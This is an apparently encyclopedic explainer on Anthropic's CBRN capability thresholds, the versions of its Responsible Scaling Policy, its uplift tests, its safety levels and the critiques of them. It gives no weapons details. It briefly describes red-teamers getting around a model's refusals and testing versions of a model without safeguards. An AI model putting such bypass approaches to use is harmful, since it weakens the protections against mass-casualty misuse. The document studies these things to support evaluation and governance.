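# Anthropic's CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

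## What Anthropic's policy is and what a capability threshold does

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its own models, on September 19, 2023. The policy describes abilities that would make a model much more dangerous and the protections that such a model should have. Some of these abilities concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. From March 2025 to February 2026, the policy contained two CBRN thresholds. CBRN-3 covered help to people with basic technical training, and CBRN-4 covered help to state weapons programs. Anthropic then replaced them with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

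When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it defined catastrophic risks as risks of a model directly causing large-scale devastation. People could misuse a model, for example to make biological weapons, or a model could act on its own against its designers' intentions. The CBRN thresholds deal with misuse.

No law required Anthropic to write its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and the company can change it. *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026), describes the policy as "our voluntary framework". The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. A commitment in the RSP therefore lasts only as long as the board keeps it there. Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect,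 so outsiders can see what changed.

Anthropic also does most of the checking. After the policy's first year, it reported several lapses, including finishing a round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organization that studies AI governance, names three later laws that built on company frameworks of this kind: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic addresses its duties under such laws in separate documents.

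### Who decides

Under the 2.x versions, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safely below a threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff write a Capability Report in which they present the test results, argue that the threshold is far enough away and recommend what to do about release. If the two executives want to go ahead, they must first share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure does not require either body to vote.

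A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers whether Anthropic's protections are good enough and goes through the same process. The executives must reapprove the protections at least once a year. Anthropic also seeks comments from experts inside and outside the company, though in ordinary cases mainly to improve its methods for next time. It expected to collect comments beforehand only for high-stakes decisions.

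This arrangement depends heavily on the judgment of two people. One runs a business that earns money by releasing models, and the other also decides how to interpret unclear wording in the policy. Version 3.4 keeps them in charge, with one exception. The board and the trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway.

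### The if-then structure

The RSP began as a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain ability, called a Capability Threshold, Anthropic would apply certain protections, called the Required Safeguards. Anthropic wrote down the main thresholds before it had models that reached them, so that the debate over what would count as too dangerous could happen before a product was ready for release. The arrangement also means that Anthropic doesn't have to apply the most burdensome protections to weaker models.

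If a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready, version 2.2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending sensitive subjects to a less capable model. If those measures failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

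Version 3.0 of the policy, in effect since February 2026, loosened the link between capability thresholds and required safeguards. It lists Anthropic's own plans separately from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors do not.

### The threshold, the tests and the safeguards

News reports and even careful commentary tend to run these together, and most misreadings of the CBRN thresholds start there.

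A capability threshold is a written description of something a model can do. CBRN-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The definition doesn't set a passing test score, so someone has to judge how much help counts as significant.

The tests are evidence about whether a model fits the description. Under version 2.2 Anthropic begins with a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it examined thoroughly. Two things can trigger a full assessment. One is a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in algorithms. The other is six months' worth of better techniques for getting results out of models. The full assessment has four parts:

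- Anthropic maps the most likely and most consequential ways in which someone could do harm with the model.
- It runs tests that could give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills.
- It tries to draw out the model's best performance, with the resources a realistic attacker would have.
- It forecasts informally how much results might improve before the next round.

The policy does not fix any of these tests. Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance, but Anthropic dropped that approach in version 2.0 because its most accurate tests kept changing and a fixed set might miss new dangers. Since then, Anthropic has had to use whatever evidence it has to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold.

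Anthropic's safeguards for CBRN-3 are the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which protects against misuse by users, and the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects against theft of a model's weights, mainly by non-state attackers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, so good filters alone are not enough.

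A model can do very well on one test and still be below the threshold, because making a weapon takes many steps and a test may cover only one of them. Effective filters don't bring a model below the threshold, because the model still has the ability. So Anthropic tests versions of its models without the safety training that might hide that ability.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological material. A laboratory that works with a more dangerous organism must take stricter precautions, such as tighter control over who enters. Similarly, Anthropic's scheme requires stricter safeguards for a more dangerous model.

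Anthropic briefly described the levels in its 2023 announcement. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed its own models of the time, covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave information that was too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level abilities to act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

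Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that biosafety levels are fairly stable, whereas it expected to revise its own levels quickly. It did revise them quickly. In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it. Since version 2.0, in October 2024, it has referred only to safeguards, so the phrase "ASL-3 model" is no longer strictly accurate, although people still use it for a model under ASL-3 safeguards. In the 3.x versions, Anthropic keeps the term for protections it already has in place, but no longer uses the levels to define what future models will need, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for that.

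A threshold's number can differ from the number of the ASL it requires. CBRN-3 requires ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4. But version 2.2 also has a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and it requires ASL-3 security.

### Uplift and baseline

The usual measure of "help" in the CBRN thresholds is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The resources they have without the model are the baseline.

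Suppose a hundred people who have never repaired a bicycle try to fix slipping gears using a manual and a search engine, and thirty succeed. Another hundred beginners get the manual, the search engine and an AI model, and fifty succeed. The model's uplift is 20 percentage points. If the first group had received only the bicycle, perhaps five would have succeeded, and the same model would have looked far more useful. With professional mechanics, the uplift might be close to zero, since nearly all would succeed without the model.

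A figure for uplift means little without knowing who received the help and what they already had. In 2023, Anthropic gave search engines and textbooks as examples of the baseline. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard in version 2.2 uses "other available tools" as the baseline, which arguably includes other companies' AI models. If so, the baseline rises as those models improve, and the same help from Claude counts as less uplift each year.

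### Treating a model as over a threshold

Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is far enough below it that the safeguards are not needed. Under the 2.x versions of the policy, if Anthropic cannot show this, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even if it has not proved that the model is dangerous.

Testers may find that a model helps beginners somewhat on some tasks, but be unable to tell whether this amounts to significant help with a whole weapon. Version 2.2 allows only for the existing safeguards or the stronger ones, and Anthropic must apply the stronger ones when in doubt. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that there might be a substantial period when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out that they had reached it. Anthropic also wanted a margin for error because outsiders may find ways to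 get more out of a model in the months after testing. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards on this basis to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The rule makes sense if missing a danger would do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution, which is hard to dispute for weapons capable of mass casualties. It still relies on judgment, because the same two executives decide whether the case for ruling out a threshold is good enough. That judgment has become harder for at least one threshold, AI R&D-4. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling it out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

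If Anthropic cannot rule out CBRN-3 and moves a model to ASL-3 safeguards, it must also run a follow-up assessment to show that the model is far enough below any threshold for which those safeguards would be too weak. From version 2.1 of the policy onward, that meant CBRN-4.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests and safety decisions, Anthropic says it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, whereas it says it judges Claude Mythos 5.1, another 2026 model, to have them. "Judge" refers to a finding about the model, while "treat" may refer only to a decision about safeguards. The difference mattered a great deal for Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic may not have meant much by it for these two models, since it also found that they performed much alike on its chemical and biological tests.

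### Versions of the policy

The wording of the CBRN-3 threshold dates from version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. Later accounts often date CBRN-3 to that month, but the label "CBRN-3" does not appear in that version. Version 2.1, in March 2025, introduced the labels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 and added the CBRN-4 threshold itself. The latest known version as of early December 2026 is 3.4.

- **1.0, September 19, 2023:** the first policy, with a misuse trigger inside the definition of ASL-3.
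- **2.0, October 15, 2024:** Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards, including a CBRN threshold still without a label.
- **2.1, March 31, 2025:** the names CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, and a new threshold for help to state programs.
- **2.2, May 14, 2025:** a narrower ASL-3 Security Standard, which no longer covers sophisticated insiders.
- **3.0, February 24, 2026:** a complete rewrite, with two chemical and biological thresholds in place of CBRN-3 and CBRN-4.
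- **3.1, April 2, 2026:** a clearer threshold for automated AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy does not require it.
- **3.2, April 29, 2026:** power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, its regular public assessments of the dangers from its models.
- **3.3, May 26, 2026:** new wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons.
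- **3.4, July 8, 2026:** another revision of the threshold for automated AI research, and changes to what Risk Reports cover and who sees them unredacted.

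## September 2023: the misuse trigger in version 1.0

Version 1.0 of the RSP covered CBRN weapons under a general misuse trigger, which also covered cyberattacks, and had no separate CBRN threshold. This trigger was one of two criteria that defined an ASL-3 model. The other was about models that could act on their own. A model that met either criterion needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic defined the misuse half by risk rather than by a particular skill. A model met the definition if access to it would substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, "either by proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". A model proliferates a capability when it lets more people do what only a few could do before. Lowering costs helps people who could already carry out an attack but would find it slow or expensive. New methods are attacks that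 nobody could have made without the model. Any one of these was enough, so the wording could cover a model that taught beginners an existing method as well as one that helped experts develop a new one.

Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model, that would not have happened without it. A model that could help only with smaller attacks did not meet the definition.

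### The baseline and the 1% allowance

Anthropic compared the risk from its models with "today's baseline level of risk" from sources such as search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which each company could excuse its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's.

The rest of the baseline could change. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might move a model from ASL-3 back to ASL-2 if defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available. This seems inconsistent with the word "today's", which suggests a baseline fixed in September 2023.

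A model met the definition if it could give the dangerous help immediately, or after additional training and tooling that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million. Anthropic was concerned that someone could steal a model and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. This would almost certainly cost less than the limit, so a model's refusals did not count in its favor. Because the limit is a share of the training cost, it rises as models become more expensive to train, even if attackers have no more money to spend.

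The allowance was also hard to apply. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to draw a dangerous ability out of a model and training the model to have it.

### What Anthropic had not yet defined

The trigger did not identify who would receive the help. Anthropic expected the risk to rise first among non-state attackers, such as terrorists and hacker groups. It left states, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, to higher ASLs. But a non-state attacker could be a lone beginner or an organization with trained scientists, and a model that greatly helps one may be useless to the other. Anthropic first named a particular kind of user in October 2024, when it chose people with basic technical backgrounds.

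Anthropic also didn't say how large an increase in risk was "substantial". In an appendix, it described the help it was worried about as having enough "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. This adds some detail about the kind of help, but "significantly" is no easier to measure than "substantial". Anthropic didn't publish a test for misuse either.

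The autonomy trigger in the same document was much more specific. Anthropic listed five example tasks, such as adding a feature to a piece of web software, that should each take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per try. It reached the threshold if it passed at least 50% of the tasks, which meant three of the five. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected to change them, but an outsider could at least compare a reported score with the pass mark.

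Secrecy explains some of the difference, since a published test of weapons knowledge could itself be dangerous. However, Anthropic also had not settled what to test. It acknowledged disagreements "about every layer" of the problem, from which threats were realistic to how much extra risk mattered. It planned to fill the gap in three steps, each depending on the one before:

1. **Threat models.** Work out which people might attempt which kind of attack, how likely they would be to try and succeed, how bad the result would be, and how much a model would change this.
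2. **Capabilities.** Decide which improvements in a model's abilities would raise the risk from those threats past an acceptable point. This required a clear baseline and a definition of a significant increase.
3. **Evaluations.** Find measurable signs that a model has those abilities, or will have them if it becomes larger.

Anthropic began with biology, planning a written report and a series of workshops with biosecurity experts. So when the policy took effect, the company had promised to act on a threshold whose main terms it was still defining.

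### The biology tests that preceded the policy

Anthropic had some evidence behind the trigger. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published in July, describes six months of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing a private version of the model that lacked the public version's monitoring, and learned how to get around the model's refusals.

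The experts found that the best models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic thought access to tools might help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work compared with the internet alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and that the danger might become real within two to three years.

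Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was. This kind of red-teaming also can't measure uplift, because experts who question a model learn what information it can provide but not how much it would help someone less expert. Anthropic recognized this and called for repeated experiments comparing the speedup from a model with the speedup from a search engine.

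It also found that changes to training reduced harmful answers and that automatic filters made it harder to collect the many correct pieces of information an attacker would need. Both measures became part of the RSP's safeguards.

In September, Anthropic wrote that there was "a real risk" that the generation after Claude 2, its main model at the time, would reach ASL-3.

### What the trigger required

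If a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect its weights from theft before training it further. The security measures had to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed and prevent states from stealing the weights without significant expense.

The company also had to add protections against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. World-class experts had to try to get seriously dangerous help from the complete system, including its refusals and filters, and fail. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. It would also detect misuse automatically and keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. The most dangerous abilities might be available only to a small number of vetted users, such as cancer researchers.

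### The 4x interval and the 6x buffer

Anthropic promised to test for signs of the next ASL every time effective compute increased fourfold, even in the middle of training, because a model can become more capable before its training ends. It would also test every three months, in case new techniques had made an existing model more capable.

The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a 6x buffer, meaning a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous as to set off the warning.

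Suppose Anthropic tests a model at 100 units of effective compute and finds nothing. The warning level is 110 units, and a 6x buffer puts the danger level at 660. The next test, at 400 units, detects that the model is well past the warning level. The model is still below the danger level, so Anthropic can finish its tests and decide what to do. If the buffer were only 3x, the danger level would be 330, and the model would pass it before the second test.

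After a warning, Anthropic would turn on the ASL-3 security measures if they were ready. If not, it would pause training and study whether the model was close to ASL-3 or the test had been too cautious. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. The policy didn't specify who would carry out this study.

The scheme works only if the developer knows how far the warning level is from the danger level, and Anthropic had not yet defined the danger level for misuse.

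### Claude 3 Opus, 2024

Anthropic called the Claude 3 models the first full test of its evaluation process. Its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reports that it tested Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the models, in a version that refused fewer requests. The misuse tests covered biology and cybersecurity. The card describes no separate tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Experts had told Anthropic that it was hard to set a strict misuse threshold with much confidence, so it chose two "early indicators" with a fairly low bar. Meeting either one would have led to talks with experts and a close reading of the model's answers, but would not automatically have made Opus an ASL-3 model.

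- **Help to people:** people below expert level become more than 25% more accurate on a set of advanced questions relevant to biological weapons when they use the model than when they use Google alone.
- **Improvement on the previous model:** the model does 25% better than Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biology questions.

The policy did not specify a kind of user or an amount of help, so Anthropic had to choose both for its tests. It was still unclear whether "25%" meant percentage points or a proportional gain. If the Google group got 40% of the questions right, the other group would have to exceed 65% on the first reading but only 50% on the second. The comparison with Claude 2.1 has a different weakness, because it shows how quickly models are improving but not how close they are to being dangerous.

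Opus reached neither indicator. In the human trial, participants who used the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time than those who had only the internet. Anthropic found no difference in accuracy or time when the safeguards were on. Opus did better than Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice test, but not by enough to trigger a review. It did worse on some experimental tests of biological design, where Anthropic suspected that it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

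Anthropic kept the Claude 3 models at ASL-2, and its outside experts agreed that Opus had not reached the biological indicators. The conclusion seems reasonable, since the model helped only a little, and only with answering questions, which is a long way from making a weapon. But the evidence was thin, and Anthropic acknowledged that it did "not comprehensively rule out risk". Anthropic relied partly on the margin built into its thresholds to compensate for imperfect testing.

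The autonomy result was easier to interpret because Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, so it could not have reached the 50% mark.

A few months later, Anthropic explained that it had chosen numerical limits for its tests in advance because they make it harder for a company to relax its standards under pressure to release a product, although they may be "somewhat crude or arbitrary". It also reported that experts disagreed about which CBRN risks to prioritize, and admitted that parts of the policy were ambiguous.

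### The lapses Anthropic admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. Besides the late tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's ability, Anthropic admitted two lapses that bear on how firm the triggers were. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although its wording arguably required an update. Its tests in one domain, which it did not name, were also "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer".

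The missing buffer seems the most serious of the four, because the interval between tests depended on it. Anthropic said nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence, so it had used observations and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because models were improving fairly smoothly as they grew. The models it had tested may well have improved that way, but in May of the same year Anthropic had written that each new generation had "emergent capabilities" that made future models unusually hard to anticipate.

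In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which announced version 2.0, the company added that its tests still showed its models were far enough from the thresholds. This is some reassurance about the 2024 models, but it doesn't show that the planned 6x margin ever existed in the relevant domain.

### The promise about ASL-4

Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 open in 2023 but promised to set out the abilities that would make a model ASL-4, and the tests for them, before it continued training any model that had triggered the ASL-3 warning. This meant the next threshold would always be in place. Without it, Anthropic could keep making models more dangerous under ASL-3 safeguards, with no agreed point at which those safeguards became too weak.

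It also offered an early guess at the misuse part of ASL-4, which was that AI would have become "the primary source of national security risk in a major area", such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A related test was whether releasing the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. This was a far higher bar than ASL-3, where a model only had to add substantially to the risk. Anthropic stressed that the final version might look nothing like this guess. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's summary of its policy for the British government, described ASL-4 as too far from current systems to define.

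In May 2024, Anthropic repeated the promise in slightly different words. It also wrote that ASL-3 safeguards would not be enough for a model that could give dangerous abilities to state groups or groups with substantial state support. CBRN-4 later covered this risk, but Anthropic dropped the promise to define ASL-4 in advance.

### Early criticism

Much of the early criticism was about measuring risk against a baseline. In *Responsible Scaling*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) argued that the baseline was uncertain and could change, and that companies might pick whichever estimate suited them. They wanted an absolute limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, and separate limits for biological and cyber misuse.

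Anderson-Samways and colleagues used figures from other industries to show how much this could matter. For accidents that kill at least 1,000 people, regulators and industry bodies accept a maximum risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year. The researchers took Anthropic's guess at ASL-4 to mean that AI would add as much risk in an area as all other sources combined. They cited research that put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 a year. On those numbers, AI could add a risk 100 times higher than the most permissive industry limit before a model reached ASL-4. They tentatively proposed setting the ASL-4 threshold within the industry range and the ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower, at no more than 1 in a million a year.

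The comparison is a good argument against the ASL-4 guess, but an absolute limit may not have worked better in practice. Anthropic would have had to estimate the chance that a particular model leads to a biological attack, and there is very little data for that. For risks that are hard to quantify, the report suggested using descriptions alongside the numbers.

*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* objected that a baseline of whatever search engines can find would be easy to get around. If dangerous information appeared online, a model could repeat it without adding to the measured risk, and a company might even benefit from the information being there. The post proposed a fixed baseline, such as what search engines offered in 2021, but accepted that this could stop models from discussing harmless newer subjects.

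Vaniver also doubted that testing could show that a model lacked an ability. One commenter replied that companies looking for a specific danger should notice early signs of it, and that the safety buffer was there to give them time. Vaniver answered that even with a buffer, there is a moment when a company with ASL-2 security has a model that needs ASL-3. The lapse that Anthropic later admitted weakens the commenter's argument, which relied on the buffer.

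Other critics thought the threshold was too vague. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) complained that without stated probabilities nobody could tell whether a company had kept risk to an acceptable level. The post quoted a more specific threshold from ARC Evals, an organization that had advised Anthropic on its policy, under which a model would be too dangerous if it made most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing biological weapons as specialists with PhDs were without AI. simeon_c still asked why it should be most of them, and whether 10% would be acceptable.

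In a reply, the commenter evhub agreed that existing policies of this kind were insufficient, but argued that putting them into law would make better regulation easier to pass later. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an advocate of the approach, similarly argues for starting early, because even preliminary policies like Anthropic's create urgency around safeguards and make a pause more likely if the safeguards aren't ready. Neither argument addresses the complaint that the misuse trigger was vague. A participant in the online discussion *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy an "IOU on the most important questions", and thought this was "probably ok-ish".

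## October 2024: a threshold defined by who is helped

Version 2.0 of the RSP, which took effect on October 15, 2024, split the old misuse trigger. It gave CBRN weapons their own threshold, which had no label until March 2025. It put cyberattacks on a list of capabilities that Anthropic would keep investigating, without yet committing to particular safeguards.

Anthropic gave two different definitions of the CBRN threshold in the same document, one in a table near the beginning and a more detailed one in Appendix C.

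| Element | Main table | Appendix C |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "basic STEM backgrounds" and "no initial specialized expertise" |
| Help | "significantly help" | "significantly assist" |
| Outcome | "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" |
| Time and means | none given | funding and up to one year |
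| Baseline | none given | "2023-level online resources" |

STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

### The person and the help

Anthropic kept only the old trigger's concern about spreading a dangerous capability to more people. It reasoned that a model that helped beginners "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause this sort of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defenses to improve enough to compensate.

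A model that let experienced weapons scientists work twice as fast would therefore not meet the new threshold unless it also helped beginners. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of the new version, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the CBRN threshold was not really weaker, except that it might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state attackers. This is a fair reading, though the omission may not have mattered much in 2024, because a model that mainly explains established science probably helps beginners more than experts.

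A STEM degree is a loose measure of what someone can do. Graduates in computer science and microbiology both have one, but they would start a biological project with very different knowledge. The phrase "no initial specialized expertise" suggests the threshold means people like the computer scientist, although the main table seems to include both. The threshold also covers groups, and several graduates from different fields may together know more than any one of them does.

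Anthropic also dropped the minimum size of harm that version 1.0 had set. Read literally, the new wording covers even a crude weapon that could injure a few people. Anthropic doesn't seem to have read it that way, since its tests concentrated on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

The hardest word to apply is "significantly", which Anthropic did not define. Its blog post about the new version, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), used "meaningfully assist" instead, which is no clearer. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), a paper on such policies, raises the same problem with OpenAI's framework, saying that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance at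 least partly in numbers. Anthropic did have some numbers by February 2025, but it published them with the test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than in the policy.

### "And" in the table, "or" in the appendix

To meet the threshold in the main table, a model has to help someone create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, but under Appendix C, help with any one of these is enough.

Suppose an attack has two stages, obtaining a weapon and deploying it. Without the model, a science graduate with money and a year to spend has a 10% chance of obtaining the weapon and no chance of deploying it successfully. With the model, the chance of obtaining it rises to 60%, but the chance of deploying it stays at zero. The model meets the definition in Appendix C because it significantly helps the graduate obtain a weapon, but it doesn't meet the definition in the main table because the graduate still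 can't deploy one.

The conflict mostly disappears if the graduate has some chance of using the weapon without the model's help. If that chance is 20%, and the model doesn't change it, the chance of completing both stages rises from 2% to 12%. A model that makes an attack six times as likely has arguably helped with all of it, even though its advice covers only one stage.

The wording also affects how hard it is to rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Under the main table, Anthropic could do so by showing that the model leaves people stuck at one essential stage. Under Appendix C, it would have to show that the model gives no significant help at any stage, which is much harder for a model that knows a lot of biology.

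Anthropic introduced the main table as a summary of Appendix C, which suggests that the appendix's "or" should prevail. The announcement also uses "or" ("creating or deploying"). But when Anthropic applied the threshold to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used the main table's "and". The difference may just be loose drafting. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive would decide what it meant, and Anthropic would try to clarify it in the next update.

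### A year, some money and the internet of 2023

Anthropic assumed that its hypothetical attackers had up to one year and some funding, though it named no sum. Testers therefore can't dismiss a threat because a beginner couldn't afford the equipment. A model that cut a project from fourteen months to ten would change what an attacker could do within the one-year limit, but one that cut a project from five years to two would not, even though it would save far more time.

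Anthropic now fixed the baseline as the online resources available in 2023, similar to what Vaniver had proposed. Version 1.0 had allowed the baseline to change as information spread or defenses improved. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it wanted to "measure risk relative to the world in 2023" to learn how much risk the current generations of models were creating.

A fixed baseline date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose each of four successive models raises beginners' success rate by 10 percentage points over the model before it. If Anthropic compared each model with the previous one, it would find an uplift of 10 points every time and might never act. Compared with 2023, the fourth model's uplift is 40 points. Meta's baseline instead consists of textbooks, the internet and existing AI, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift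 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares several developers' frameworks.

The disadvantage is that Anthropic may have to protect a model that offers nothing people can't already get from a competitor. The protections would then cost money and block some legitimate questions while doing little to prevent an attack. Anthropic allowed for this in another footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards, because it would be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to go further and publish, for example, the number of deaths per year it expected to cause.

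Anthropic fixed only the threshold's baseline. The one for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard moves as other tools improve.

Researchers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2023. Search engines have since added AI-written answers, which may help the control group do better than it would have in 2023 and so make the measured uplift too low. Anthropic conceded that the comparison "is hard to make in practice" and described its note as a clarification of the concept. It's also unclear whether the online resources of 2023 include the chatbots that were already online that year. Version 1.0 explicitly excluded other companies' language models, but version 2.0 does not.

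### The confidential list

In a footnote to the CBRN definition, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". In the meantime, it maintained a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would lead it to apply stronger protections, and it planned to keep the list up to date. It treated the list as sensitive but planned to share it with organizations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

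The secrecy is easy to defend because a list of the abilities that most worry experts could show an attacker where a model would help most. But it also hides part of the working threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the list is stricter or looser than the published sentence, or whether Anthropic has changed it. Changes to the RSP need board approval and an entry in a public changelog, but the footnote sets no such conditions for the list. The institutes could at least compare the list with a model's results, although the policy gave them no power over the decision.

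### From fixed tests to a written case

Under version 2.0, Anthropic's staff had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic borrowed the idea from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to operate. Companies use them in industries where failures can be disastrous.

The staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". These enhancements are techniques that a moderately resourced group could use to improve the capabilities of a finished model. The staff had to succeed at all four parts of the case.

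They began with threat models, each of which combines an attacker, a route to an attack, the points where a model's ability is the bottleneck, and a kind of harm. They had to map the main ones and argue convincingly that no threat they had left out carried substantial risk, which is difficult when experts disagree about which threats matter.

In the evaluations that followed, the staff had to explain any low score and check that a badly designed test had not caused it. They also had to include any findings from outside testers.

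During elicitation, the attempt to draw out a model's full ability, the staff had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its refusals. At a minimum, they trained the test versions to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. Version 2.0 replaced the old 1% allowance for extra training with the resources a realistic attacker would have.

Finally, the staff had to forecast how much the results might improve with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests. These forecasts replaced the 6x buffer. Anthropic called them informal and wrote that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough" to predict confidently how large the buffer should be.

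If the staff could not make this case, the model counted as over the threshold. Anthropic had already announced this rule in May 2024. The rule partly makes up for the vague wording, because doubt about what "significantly" means should lead to more protection.

Tests specified in advance could go out of date, miss new dangers, or be stricter than the danger justified, and Anthropic found it impractical to have the board approve each new set. It also doubled the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had taken time that teams could have used to improve their methods. These are sensible reasons, but Anthropic had written in May that limits set in advance help a company resist pressure to relax its standards. Under version 2.0, resisting that pressure depended on the people who wrote and judged the case.

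Anthropic still used test scores to judge whether a model might have reached the threshold. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, explained that staff often called the capability threshold a "red line". A "yellow line" was the test score above which they could no longer rule out that a model had reached the red line. They meant it to be lower than the score of a definitely dangerous model, so Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards at that lower score.

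### Objections to the new method

Henry, of SaferAI, judged version 2.0 weaker and vaguer than version 1.0. Stein-Perlman agreed that it was vaguer but pointed out that version 1.0 hadn't defined its thresholds precisely either. This is a good answer for CBRN weapons, because version 1.0 had a pass mark for autonomy but none for misuse. Version 2.0 named a kind of user, a period and a baseline where there had been almost nothing.

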